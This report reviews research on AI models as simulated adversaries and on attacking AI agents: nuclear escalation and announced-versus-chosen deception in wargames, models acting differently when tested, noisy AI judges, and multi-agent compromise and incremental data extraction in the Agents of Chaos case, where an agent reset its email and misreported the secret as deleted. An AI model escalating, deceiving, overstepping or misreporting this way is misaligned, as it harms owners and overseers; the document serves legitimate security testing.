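On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and stated their confidence in the prediction. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers to rank their severity. The models chose simultaneously, so neither could see the other's move first. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with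 a more aggressive one, to simulate an order going wrong, and told only the side that had made the choice.

Wargamers could use this design with human players too. The models committed to a prediction before acting, so Payne could compare their predictions with what happened. They also announced one thing and chose another, which let him measure deception without asking about it afterwards. Testers could add both the prediction and the announcement to an AI Red's move sheet.

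*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games and that strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76%. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The most useful result for testers is that deadlines changed which models won. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. The samples are small, since the percentages imply that GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline and eight with one. But a tester who had tried GPT-5.2 as Red only in open-ended games would have thought it a weak opponent, and might have been badly wrong about how it would play when time was short.

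### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works of nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. There is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it.

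They also describe a hypothesis from Payne's paper that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, is to blame. Results from the study by Rivera and colleagues suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI notes that the most escalatory and unpredictable of the study's five models was the only one that had not gone through this training. This one model can't settle the matter, because it also differed from the other four in other ways.

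League and Dawson (2026) offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and expected their AI players to escalate. In their first game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, they gave one power, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

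League and Dawson therefore suggest that the escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than the disposition of the models. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this proves little. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu and, in the first two games, set their own goals. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying whether players have a menu and whether they set their own goals. The assigned goals are responsible if escalation drops whenever players set their own, with or without a menu, and the menu is responsible if escalation drops whenever players write their own moves, whoever sets the goals. Escalation on the scale Payne found might also require both an assigned goal and a menu.

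The human experiments give their explanation some support. SIGNAL's players had fixed goals, a score and a hand of cards that included nuclear weapons, and they used those weapons in most games. The teams in Schneider and colleagues' game wrote their own goals, often a return to the status quo, and rarely used nuclear weapons. If rules can have this effect on people, a high rate of nuclear use among AI players isn't enough to show that the models are unusually warlike. Testing that would require people and models to play the same game, with the same goals and moves.

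Goals and disposition may both explain a model's behavior, however. The same order to settle a dispute might lead one model to negotiate harder and another to launch missiles. The proposed study uses a single model at first, so it could show that goals matter, but not whether they matter equally for every model. League and Dawson leave that question for a later study.

This affects how testers should brief an AI Red. "Steal as much as you can by Friday" and "make money from this access" are both reasonable instructions for a simulated fraudster, but they may produce very different campaigns. The first is likely to encourage a quick raid, which the company may be good at detecting. If a test uses only that instruction, its result could depend more on the briefing than on the defence.

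### An AI in the adversary cell

An AI Red is cheap, doesn't get tired and can play hundreds of games in the time a human cell needs for one. But League and Dawson warn that repetition doesn't remove a model's bias. A thousand games with one model show how that model behaves, but not how a thousand different attackers would behave. Testers need several models, several briefings and evidence from outside the models to compare them with.

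Models may also repeat familiar stories. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a fraudster might likewise try invoice scams from its training data and ignore an unusual weakness in the scenario. League and Dawson suggest starting from a historical case and changing it step by step to see when the model stops following history. Testers could start from a documented fraud, remove the weakness the real criminals used, and add a different one.

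An AI player may also change its behaviour if it recognises a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that language models judge war differently during an alignment test, which checks whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. The paper studied judgements rather than moves in a long game, but if signs of a test make an AI Red less aggressive, the defence will look better than it is. If they also make the defending agents more careful, the overestimate will grow.

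Panda and Reddie, like NATO Allied Command Transformation, don't count games between AI players as wargames. They reason that the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement, and AI players provide data only about AI. League and Dawson would widen the definition to cover any decision-maker. The disagreement mostly matters little for agent testing, because the tester wants data about AI when the attacker is itself an AI agent. Panda and Reddie's warning fully applies if the attacker is a person, since AI players don't provide data about human judgement.

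The US Marine Corps is trying out a tournament that pits people against an AI adversary. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and contractors can play online against a system built by the company Strategy Robot, in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The organisers say the system uses game theory to adapt to its opponent instead of following a script. Players can then discuss their games with a language model that has access to the game data. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it can't yet show how well people do against the system. Even a clear win for the AI would show only that it plays this game well, since it might win with moves that no real enemy would choose.

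The central difficulty in replacing a human adversary cell with an AI is that the AI can be a strong opponent without behaving like a human one. Strength is enough for finding weaknesses in software, because a flaw that an AI Red exploits is real regardless of who finds it first. But the AI has to behave like a criminal gang if it is used to estimate what the gang would probably do, how soon it would give up or which risks it would refuse, and none of these experiments shows that it would.

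A company could check the resemblance on particular points by having human Red cells play a few of the same games, although a small sample can reveal a difference much more easily than it can confirm a match. Suppose human cells telephone a clerk in six games out of ten, while the AI Red does so in 10 out of 200, or 5%. Even ten games would suggest that the true rate for people is between 26% and 88%, so the AI clearly underuses the telephone. If the human cells had telephoned in only one game out of ten, their true rate could be anything from near zero to 45%, which is consistent with the AI's 5% but also with a rate of 40%.

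A company that relies on an AI Red could write a version of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For an AI Red, the stated use would matter most. If the use is finding ways to make the company's agents pay false invoices, the case needs little more than a list of successful attacks that someone else can replay. If the use is imitating the gangs that target the company's industry, the case would need the comparison with human players, repeated whenever the developer updates the model.

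Until someone has made that comparison, a mixed cell is the sensible choice. Panda and Reddie recommend language models as assistants that help human players think through what an adversary might do. In the accounts department, a fraud investigator could choose the target, decide how much risk to take and make the phone calls, while AI agents write hundreds of versions of an invoice and keep trying them. The testers should record which ideas came from the model and which of those the investigator accepted. Otherwise they won't know if the investigator has started approving whatever the model suggests, which would in effect make the cell an AI adversary.

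## Experiments on AI judges and on red-team instructions

The experiments with human and AI players changed who was playing or what they faced. Two studies of AI systems from the autumn of 2026 instead kept the play fixed and changed the judge, or kept the attacker fixed and changed its instructions. Test reports often describe the judge and the attacker's instructions in a sentence or less, so readers can't tell how much these choices affected an attack success rate.

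### The same dice under four kinds of ruling

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reused the records of nine games from a matrix-style exercise. The exercise concerned a break-in by AI agents in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what investigators could prove afterwards. Each game had seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, and six turns representing one month each. A script supplied every action, 42 per game and 378 in all.

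For each action, the player states the percentage chance of success and gives reasons for and against. The adjudicator sets a difficulty, which is the total needed to succeed, and a modifier to add to the roll of a 20-sided die. Under the exercise's own rules, the difficulty is (100 − the stated percentage) / 5, rounded, plus 1. The modifier is the number of reasons for minus the number against, capped at 3 in either direction, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

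In Epstein's worked example, a player claims an action has a 60% chance of success. The difficulty is (100 − 60) ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, which a 20-sided die reaches 60% of the time. The rules then add 2 to the roll, which raises the chance to 70%. The die shows 10, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and the same roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the difficulty and modifier. It chose a difficulty of 12 and no modifier, which gave the action a 45% chance, and the roll of 10 failed.

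Epstein ruled on all 378 actions in four ways. The rigid method used the formula alone. In the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from the formula and could adjust the result within limits if it gave a reason. In the free method, the judge set the difficulty using its own judgment and treated the player's odds as one more claim. In the last method, four models from different developers each ruled as a free judge without seeing the others' answers, and the ruling used the median of their implied chances.

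The script and the rolls never changed, so any difference in outcome came from the adjudicator. But the fixed script also meant that nobody could react to a ruling. In a live game, a player whose plan failed in turn two would do something different in turn three, and the effect of one ruling might grow or shrink.

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

An AI judge may give a different verdict when it sees the same material again. The share of outcomes that change is its noise floor. Epstein measured this by rerunning Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same actions and rolls.

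| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein expected some increase, because a judge who starts from a given number should vary less than one who starts without one. The size of the increase is the useful result. Each judge changed at least as many outcomes under free rulings as under semi-rigid ones in all nine games. The repeats took place six weeks after the first runs, so some of the variation may come from model updates.

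The noise floor also affects comparisons between judges. Under free rulings, two runs of the same judge differed on about 14.7% of outcomes, and replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5%, so the replacement added only about 3 percentage points. It added about the same under semi-rigid rulings, and with nine games Epstein couldn't rule out that the true difference was zero. A tester who changes judges without first rerunning the old one could easily mistake noise for a difference in standards.

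The semi-rigid judges were steadier partly because they started from the player's own claim. A Red that claims a 95% chance of success gets a difficulty of 2, however weak its plan. Epstein acknowledges that naval wargamers would normally use tables that don't depend on what the player says. Testers should do the same. For a forged invoice, they might start from the share of similar forgeries that the company's clerks have missed.

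Other researchers have found that AI judges are inconsistent outside games too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the one the judge usually gave on that task. About a third of the tasks produced the same verdict every time, while verdicts on a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan estimates that testers need about 11 repeats before the majority verdict settles. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports similar inconsistency on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, where even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

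The closest parallel to Epstein's comparison comes from exam marking. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had AI judges mark answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. When the judges had the full marking guidance, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between answers. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to reliability (0.880 before, 0.888 after). When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and the marks went up.

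Agent testers often have the equivalent of an official answer, because they planted the attacks themselves. If the judge knows which invoices are false, it only has to decide what the agent did with them, without first working out whether there was an attack. This is one reason Epstein's percentages may not carry over to agent tests. Epstein's judges had to imagine whether an action would work, while a judge in an agent test can often read a record of what happened. Epstein plans to try the four methods on a rubric-graded evaluation but has not yet done so.

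### Equal totals and different outcomes

Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. The panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the totals differ by only 8, which makes the two adjudicators look nearly interchangeable if only the totals are compared.

The same thing could happen with an attack success rate. Suppose a company changes its AI judge and the rate stays at 7%. The new judge may be counting different attacks as successes, so the developers could spend a month repairing a weakness that the old judge would not have counted. They would notice this only if they compared the two judges' verdicts on each attack.

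Epstein also checked whether the changes affected the exercise's published conclusions. One conclusion was that the players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents. They did so in all nine games, and this result depended on 190 rulings because many actions contributed to the support the condition needed. The result held in every adjudicator's first run, and only one repeat run reduced it, to eight games. Another conclusion was that a new generation of AI agents resumes its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine games under the rulebook and depended on 15 rulings about a single scripted action. The panel raised the count to nine. All four repeat runs also changed the count, with some raising it and some lowering it.

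Epstein therefore advises testers to count the rulings behind a conclusion before they argue about the quality of the judge. The advice is sensible, but four findings from one exercise are weak support for a general rule, and the other two fit it less well. One rested on 11 rulings and the other on 76, yet each changed by a single game under two of the six AI adjudicators. The margin of each ruling must matter as well as the number of rulings, since few judges will overturn a result when the action needs a 3 and the die shows 17.

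The count is still useful because a large test can include only a few events of a particular kind. A company might grade 500 events in its accounts department and report that the agents resist telephone fraud, although only four of the events involved a telephone call. If the same judge graded the events again, it could overturn that conclusion by changing only its verdicts on those four.

### Panels of AI judges

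Mouat recommends that human groups record how far their estimates spread, as a sign of doubt. Epstein tested this on a panel of AI judges and found that it didn't work. The correlation between the panel's spread and whether its ruling departed from the rulebook was 0.02. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes when the spread was narrow and 10.5% when it was wide. Its members could also answer "not sure", but none of them did in 1,511 rulings.

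Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that disagreement can be informative. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted their majority as right when it matched the majority of 100 people. The panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% of the time when split. The two results are compatible because Kohli measured errors, while Epstein measured departures from a formula that may be wrong. So testers should keep recording the spread and send split decisions to people. They shouldn't assume that unanimous decisions are correct, since about one in eleven in Kohli's study was wrong.

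The models often made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of judges: n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the size of the panel and r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel.

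Verga and colleagues had favoured panels in an earlier study (2024), but Kohli explains that they compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one. Testers rarely know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still protect them from a bad choice. In Lin's marking experiment, increasing the number of judges from two to six left average reliability unchanged but improved the worst case.

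Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Half the members of Epstein's panel came from two of those three developers' model families, so its four votes probably carry much less information than four independent votes would. Adding smaller open-weight models made the errors less correlated, and a mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges, but it wasn't always more accurate. On one set of questions, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On another, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three strong models 68.0%.

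Shared errors can also make a weak result look statistically significant. If five judges each read the same 100 transcripts, the tester has 500 votes but only 100 transcripts. Hossain and colleagues compared statistical tests that count every vote as a separate observation with tests that count each item once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the tests that counted every vote found a significant difference.

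Some evidence points the other way. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) keeps a panel of three judges because they apply different standards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strictest. Without Gemini, the other two would tie on 11.1% of the statements they assess. Gemini clearly affects the panel's verdicts, but its strictness doesn't necessarily make it correct.

### When the judge is wrong

Epstein's experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires have ruled on the same actions. The stability of a judge's rulings is poor evidence that they are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Clearer instructions may not help either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree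 more with one another but not with people.

Studies with human labels show more clearly how large the errors are. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), people judged that 48 of 1,040 responses to attacks were harmful, a success rate of 4.6%. Estimates from eight automated evaluators ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators disagreed on only 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. A person could read 112 responses in a day or two, so testers can correct much of the error without checking all 1,040 by hand.

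The choice of judge can even change which of two models appears safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that a rule-based judge scored as successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A persistent attacker makes judging errors more damaging. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless outputs as successful attacks, an attacker who produces only harmless outputs in 200 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that tries thousands of variations and keeps the one a judge rates as most harmful, and found that a disproportionate share of its reported success came from the judge's mistakes. On 6,642 human-labelled outputs, four widely used safety judges often did little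 better than chance. These judges were older, specialised models, and the test was hard because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged.

An adaptive Red that sees the judge's verdicts may therefore learn to satisfy the judge rather than beat the defence. This is another reason to keep adjudication closed until the game ends.

### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation should publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph that tells readers how far the results depend on the judge. It has eight items:

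1. the adjudication method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain
2. the exact model, its settings and the software that runs it
3. the text of the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the items
4. how often different judges agree
5. the judge's share of the variation in scores, or of the final score
6. the size and results of any human check
7. the number of rulings behind each main conclusion
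8. the noise floor

Testers can state the fifth item most easily if they score what software can check separately from what the judge decides. If the judge controls 15 of the 100 points, replacing it can change the total by at most 15, which could still reverse a close ranking.

Most of the statement comes from records that testers already keep, and measuring the noise floor takes one repeat run. Filling it in can be embarrassing, as Epstein's own statement shows. He didn't record the judges' settings or exact versions, and there has been no human check, though he plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions. He also runs a consultancy that sells wargames and could profit if testers adopt these methods, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. The case for publishing the eight items doesn't depend on his percentages, however.

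### What the attackers are told to do

Testers also influence the results through the instructions they write before the first attack. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. They found that the instructions and their setting vary along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. The other nine are the attackers' expertise, target, rules of conduct, role, reporting format, resources and incentives, whether they work at the same time, and how the organisers score the results.

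Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teams. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 sets, refined them automatically, and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The researchers then removed failed responses, which left 20,812.

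| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may prompt a refusal. Medium-length instructions might be long enough to restrict the attacker but too short to help it. These explanations are plausible guesses, because the experiment assigned only the kind of harm and the level of precision. Examples and definitions came with the original five templates, so any other difference between those templates could have produced the gaps in the table.

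The evidence on precision is stronger but mixed. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, 13.9% of the broad physical-harm attacks succeeded but only about 5% of the narrower ones did, perhaps because naming a lethal outcome triggered its safeguards.

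The four features together explain only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the template, the kind of harm and the target model raises that to about 10%, so most of the variation lies in the individual attacks. The differences in the table are still large enough to mislead. If a company dropped the examples from its red-team instructions between two tests, the success rate might fall by a third, and the company could credit the drop to a new filter that had no effect.

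Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target. But one AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored all the responses in the main experiment. Its random errors should largely cancel out over 20,000 attacks, but a consistent bias, such as a tendency to approve responses that resembled the examples, would not.

### Briefing an adversary cell

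Wargamers have long suspected that a briefing can determine how Red plays, as Zwarts warned. Feffer and colleagues measured this effect, but only for attacks on chatbots. Their attacker planned no campaign, risked no losses and faced no Blue that changed its defences. The attacker was always a language model, so the experiment can't show whether human players would respond to the wording in the same way. A human player, such as a fraud investigator, can fill the gaps in a vague brief from experience or ask control what it means.

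The review also shows that testers brief people and AI attackers differently. Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest strategies, and often list forbidden actions. Instructions for AI agents typically assign a role and a goal, and many tell the agent that no ethical limits apply to it. A mixed Red cell could therefore contain a cautious human and a reckless AI merely because the organisers copied each brief from the usual source. Organisers would do better to give both the same objective and limits, adding only the technical details each needs.

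A company could test how the brief affects what Red finds. It might tell one Red to harm the company, a second to steal money through the payment system, and a third to get a false invoice paid in the name of an existing supplier. Each would play several games against the same defence. If only the first Red copied the customer list, the company would learn that its narrower tests had missed a weakness because their briefs didn't ask Red to look for it.

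Examples of past frauds may help Red succeed by encouraging it to copy them. This is useful for checking known weaknesses but may discourage Red from looking for new ones, so the brief with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the best one to keep. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results. If the exact wording would help criminals, testers can describe it along the thirteen dimensions, so that readers at least know which attacks Red had a reason to try.

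## Contests and exercises that attack AI agents

A patient attacker can learn from failed attempts, coordinate attacks on several agents and keep a foothold for weeks, while a competent defender notices and responds. Contests and exercises have included each of these conditions, but seldom all of them together, and their results depend heavily on which ones the organisers allowed.

### Learning from failed attempts

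In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the contest. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI agents break the rules set for them in 44 invented scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal private data or take a forbidden financial action.

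Only about 1 attempt in 30 worked in the contest, but when Zou and colleagues turned the contest's attacks into a benchmark, nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't much safer.

The two results are consistent. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 30 chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender locked the attacker out after five failures, the chance would fall to 16%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure, and a locked-out attacker may come back under another name. Still, a company that would notice 99 suspicious invoices is much better protected than the agents in the contest, which nobody was monitoring.

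Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers a different advantage in *The Attacker Moves Second* by letting them study the defence first. They tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules). Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned automated attacks to each defence, using feedback from failed attempts, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also held a contest with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, in which entrants beat every defence they faced.

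These results are strong evidence against trusting a defence that has been tested only against a fixed list of attacks. They are weaker evidence about how long a company could resist attackers if it kept changing its defences, because the defences in the study did not change in response to the attacks. An attacker can study a published filter for as long as they like, but would find it harder to beat a private one that changes every week.

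### Attacking through several agents

Some systems divide their safety checks among several agents, so an attacker who controls one of them may still fail. In *MASTRIKE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated systems of this kind for banking, software engineering and customer relations. In each system, a main agent divides a request among group coordinators, which pass the parts on to specialists. One specialist might verify a customer's identity, another check the device the customer is using, and a third reset the password.

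The attacker is an AI agent that knows every role and reads all the messages but can't see inside the models. In the main experiment, it is allowed to control two agents. It can't control the agent that holds the dangerous tool, such as a tool that resets passwords, so it has to influence that agent through the others. The attack succeeds if the system uses the tool for the malicious purpose.

Xu and colleagues use a calculation from game theory to choose the two agents. An agent's Shapley value is how much the attack success rate rises when the attacker adds that agent to those it already controls, averaged over every order in which the attacker could add agents. The interaction index measures how much more the attacker gains from controlling two agents together than from controlling each separately.

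Suppose an accounts department has an invoice reader, an order matcher and a supplier checker. Controlling the reader never helps the attacker. Controlling either the matcher or the checker alone gives a success rate of 10%, and controlling both gives 70%. The matcher adds 10 points if the attacker takes it before the checker and 60 points if after, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The checker's is also 35, and the reader's is zero. The interaction index for the matcher and checker is 70 − 10 − 10 = 50. The method adds each pair's two Shapley values and its interaction index, then picks the pair with the highest total. Here that is the matcher and checker, with 120.

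The attacker then writes instructions for both agents together, so that their messages support each other. If the attack fails, a judge reports what blocked it and the attacker tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Xu and colleagues refined the attacks against systems running on Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other two models. They also tried four earlier methods.

| Model running the system | Best earlier method | Xu and colleagues' method |
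|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 51.0% |

In one successful attack on the simulated bank, someone asked for a password reset from an unfamiliar device. The two compromised agents accepted the customer's identity and marked the device as trusted. An honest agent warned about the risky activity, but two approvals were enough for the system to reset the password.

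The attacks were tuned on Claude, so the table doesn't show that Claude is the weakest model. The success rates are also for an attacker that already controls two agents, which in the banking system means two of the six it was allowed to attack. The experiment doesn't estimate how hard it would be to gain that control. The comparison with earlier methods may overstate the new method's advantage. One of the four earlier methods, like the new one, refined its attacks after failures, yet it scored zero everywhere, even on Gemini, where cruder methods sometimes worked. It may have been a poor fit for these systems.

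The attacks worked least often in customer relations, with success rates between 2.5% and 35% depending on the model and the goal. The low rates may have little to do with security, because the systems also performed poorly on legitimate tasks there. The system running on Claude completed none of the legitimate tasks involving sales deals, although attackers got it to approve unauthorised deals 25% of the time.

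The earlier methods didn't always work better when they controlled more agents. Their compromised agents sometimes sent conflicting messages, which the honest agents noticed. A Red cell of several AI attackers could have the same problem if each attacker plans alone.

After some of the attacks were over, Xu and colleagues also ran security filters from the software company Salesforce on the complete records. The filters had difficulty because each step looked plausible by itself, and some were twice as accurate against one group of compromised agents as against another. During the attacks, no defender suspended a suspicious agent or asked a person to look at the request, so the experiment measures how well the checks work when the attacker can probe them repeatedly and nobody repairs them.

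### Two weeks among live agents

Most tests restore the system after each attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left theirs running for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to break it. The system had six named agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, files that served as its memory, and broad control over its computer. The agents could talk to people and to one another on the chat service Discord, and could edit their own instructions.

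Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else was supposed to have less authority. The researchers could try whatever they liked and were not scored. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that came from combining a model with tools, memory and several people giving orders, and left out ordinary factual mistakes.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told the agent a fictional password and then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its email program, which cut it off from its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The owner had to set up the agent's email again by hand.

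The next day, the owner asked for a public summary of the previous day's events, and the agent's post revealed that the secret existed, though not the password itself. A test that stopped when the agent reported success would have missed both the surviving email and this post.

Another researcher ran a small campaign to get private information, in which each request built on the answer to the one before. The agent refused when he asked directly for a Social Security number that was in an email. But when he claimed to have an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent messages, the agent supplied one. He then asked for the messages' contents, which included the number and the owner's bank details. When he asked the agent to check that it had left nothing out, it produced a longer list.

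Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and count at least ten significant security breaches. They also report five cases in which the agents resisted, including by refusing to help forge an email or tamper with data. We can't calculate a success rate from these sixteen cases, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and didn't count every attempt. They don't claim to estimate one, since they set out only to prove that weaknesses exist.

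The exercise had persistence and realistic confusion about who was in charge, but little organised defence. Owners repaired things when they broke, without a common plan or a goal to protect. The agents also took less initiative than their design allowed. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents usually waited for people to tell them what to do, even after a mid-study software upgrade fixed some of the faults. Agents that worked more independently might do more damage before anyone noticed.

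### When the defender fights back

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. Each team received a computer with the same weaknesses as its opponent's. One agent on each team defended its computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

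Each match lasted 15 minutes. A team scored 100 points for capturing a file that proved it had got into a user's account, and 200 for one that proved it had full control. It could also earn up to 200 points for keeping its own services available. Twelve matches ended in a draw, usually because neither team captured anything and both kept everything running. Captured files decided only one of the other eleven. The team that lost fewer points for interrupted services won the remaining ten, including two in which each team captured one file.

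Balassone and colleagues compared attack and defence across the 46 team results, using stricter and stricter definitions of a successful defence.

| What the team achieved | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one weakness in its own | 54.3% |
| Patched a weakness and kept all services up | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

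When defending agents had to keep their services running, their success rate was not significantly different, statistically, from the attackers' rate. Without that requirement, it was more than twice as high and far above the attackers'. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login, and interrupted the services they were supposed to protect. In one match, both teams patched a weakness, but one earned no points for availability and the other won with 50 out of 200.

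The first comparison holds up fairly well. The 46 results aren't independent, because both teams in a match faced the same weaknesses, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams patched something or neither did. But if each match counts as one observation, the defenders' lead in patching still has a p-value of about 0.03, compared with the published 0.019.

The claim that attack and defence are about equal under stricter rules is less well supported. There were so few matches that, if defenders must also keep their services running, the data fit anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the strictest definition, a team that nobody broke into still fails if it patched nothing or lost a service. Only seven teams met that definition, even though attackers got into just 13 of the 46 computers. For a company that mainly wants to keep intruders out,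 the 33 computers that attackers did not get into may be the more useful number, although some of them were safe only because the attacker was incompetent.

Fifteen minutes was also very short. Of the 13 attackers that got in, six captured the user's file and only one took full control. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The scoring is still worth copying, because it penalises a defence that works by switching things off, as the port's defenders did when they closed a channel that had no mines.

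Military organisers already test people with live attacks. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes an annual NATO exercise with more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. The defenders had to keep essential services running during attacks on simulated infrastructure and military systems.

### AI attackers who stop attacking

Balassone and colleagues couldn't always tell why an attack had failed. The defence might have worked, or the attacking agent might have missed the weakness or done nothing. All three lower the attack success rate and so make the defence look effective.

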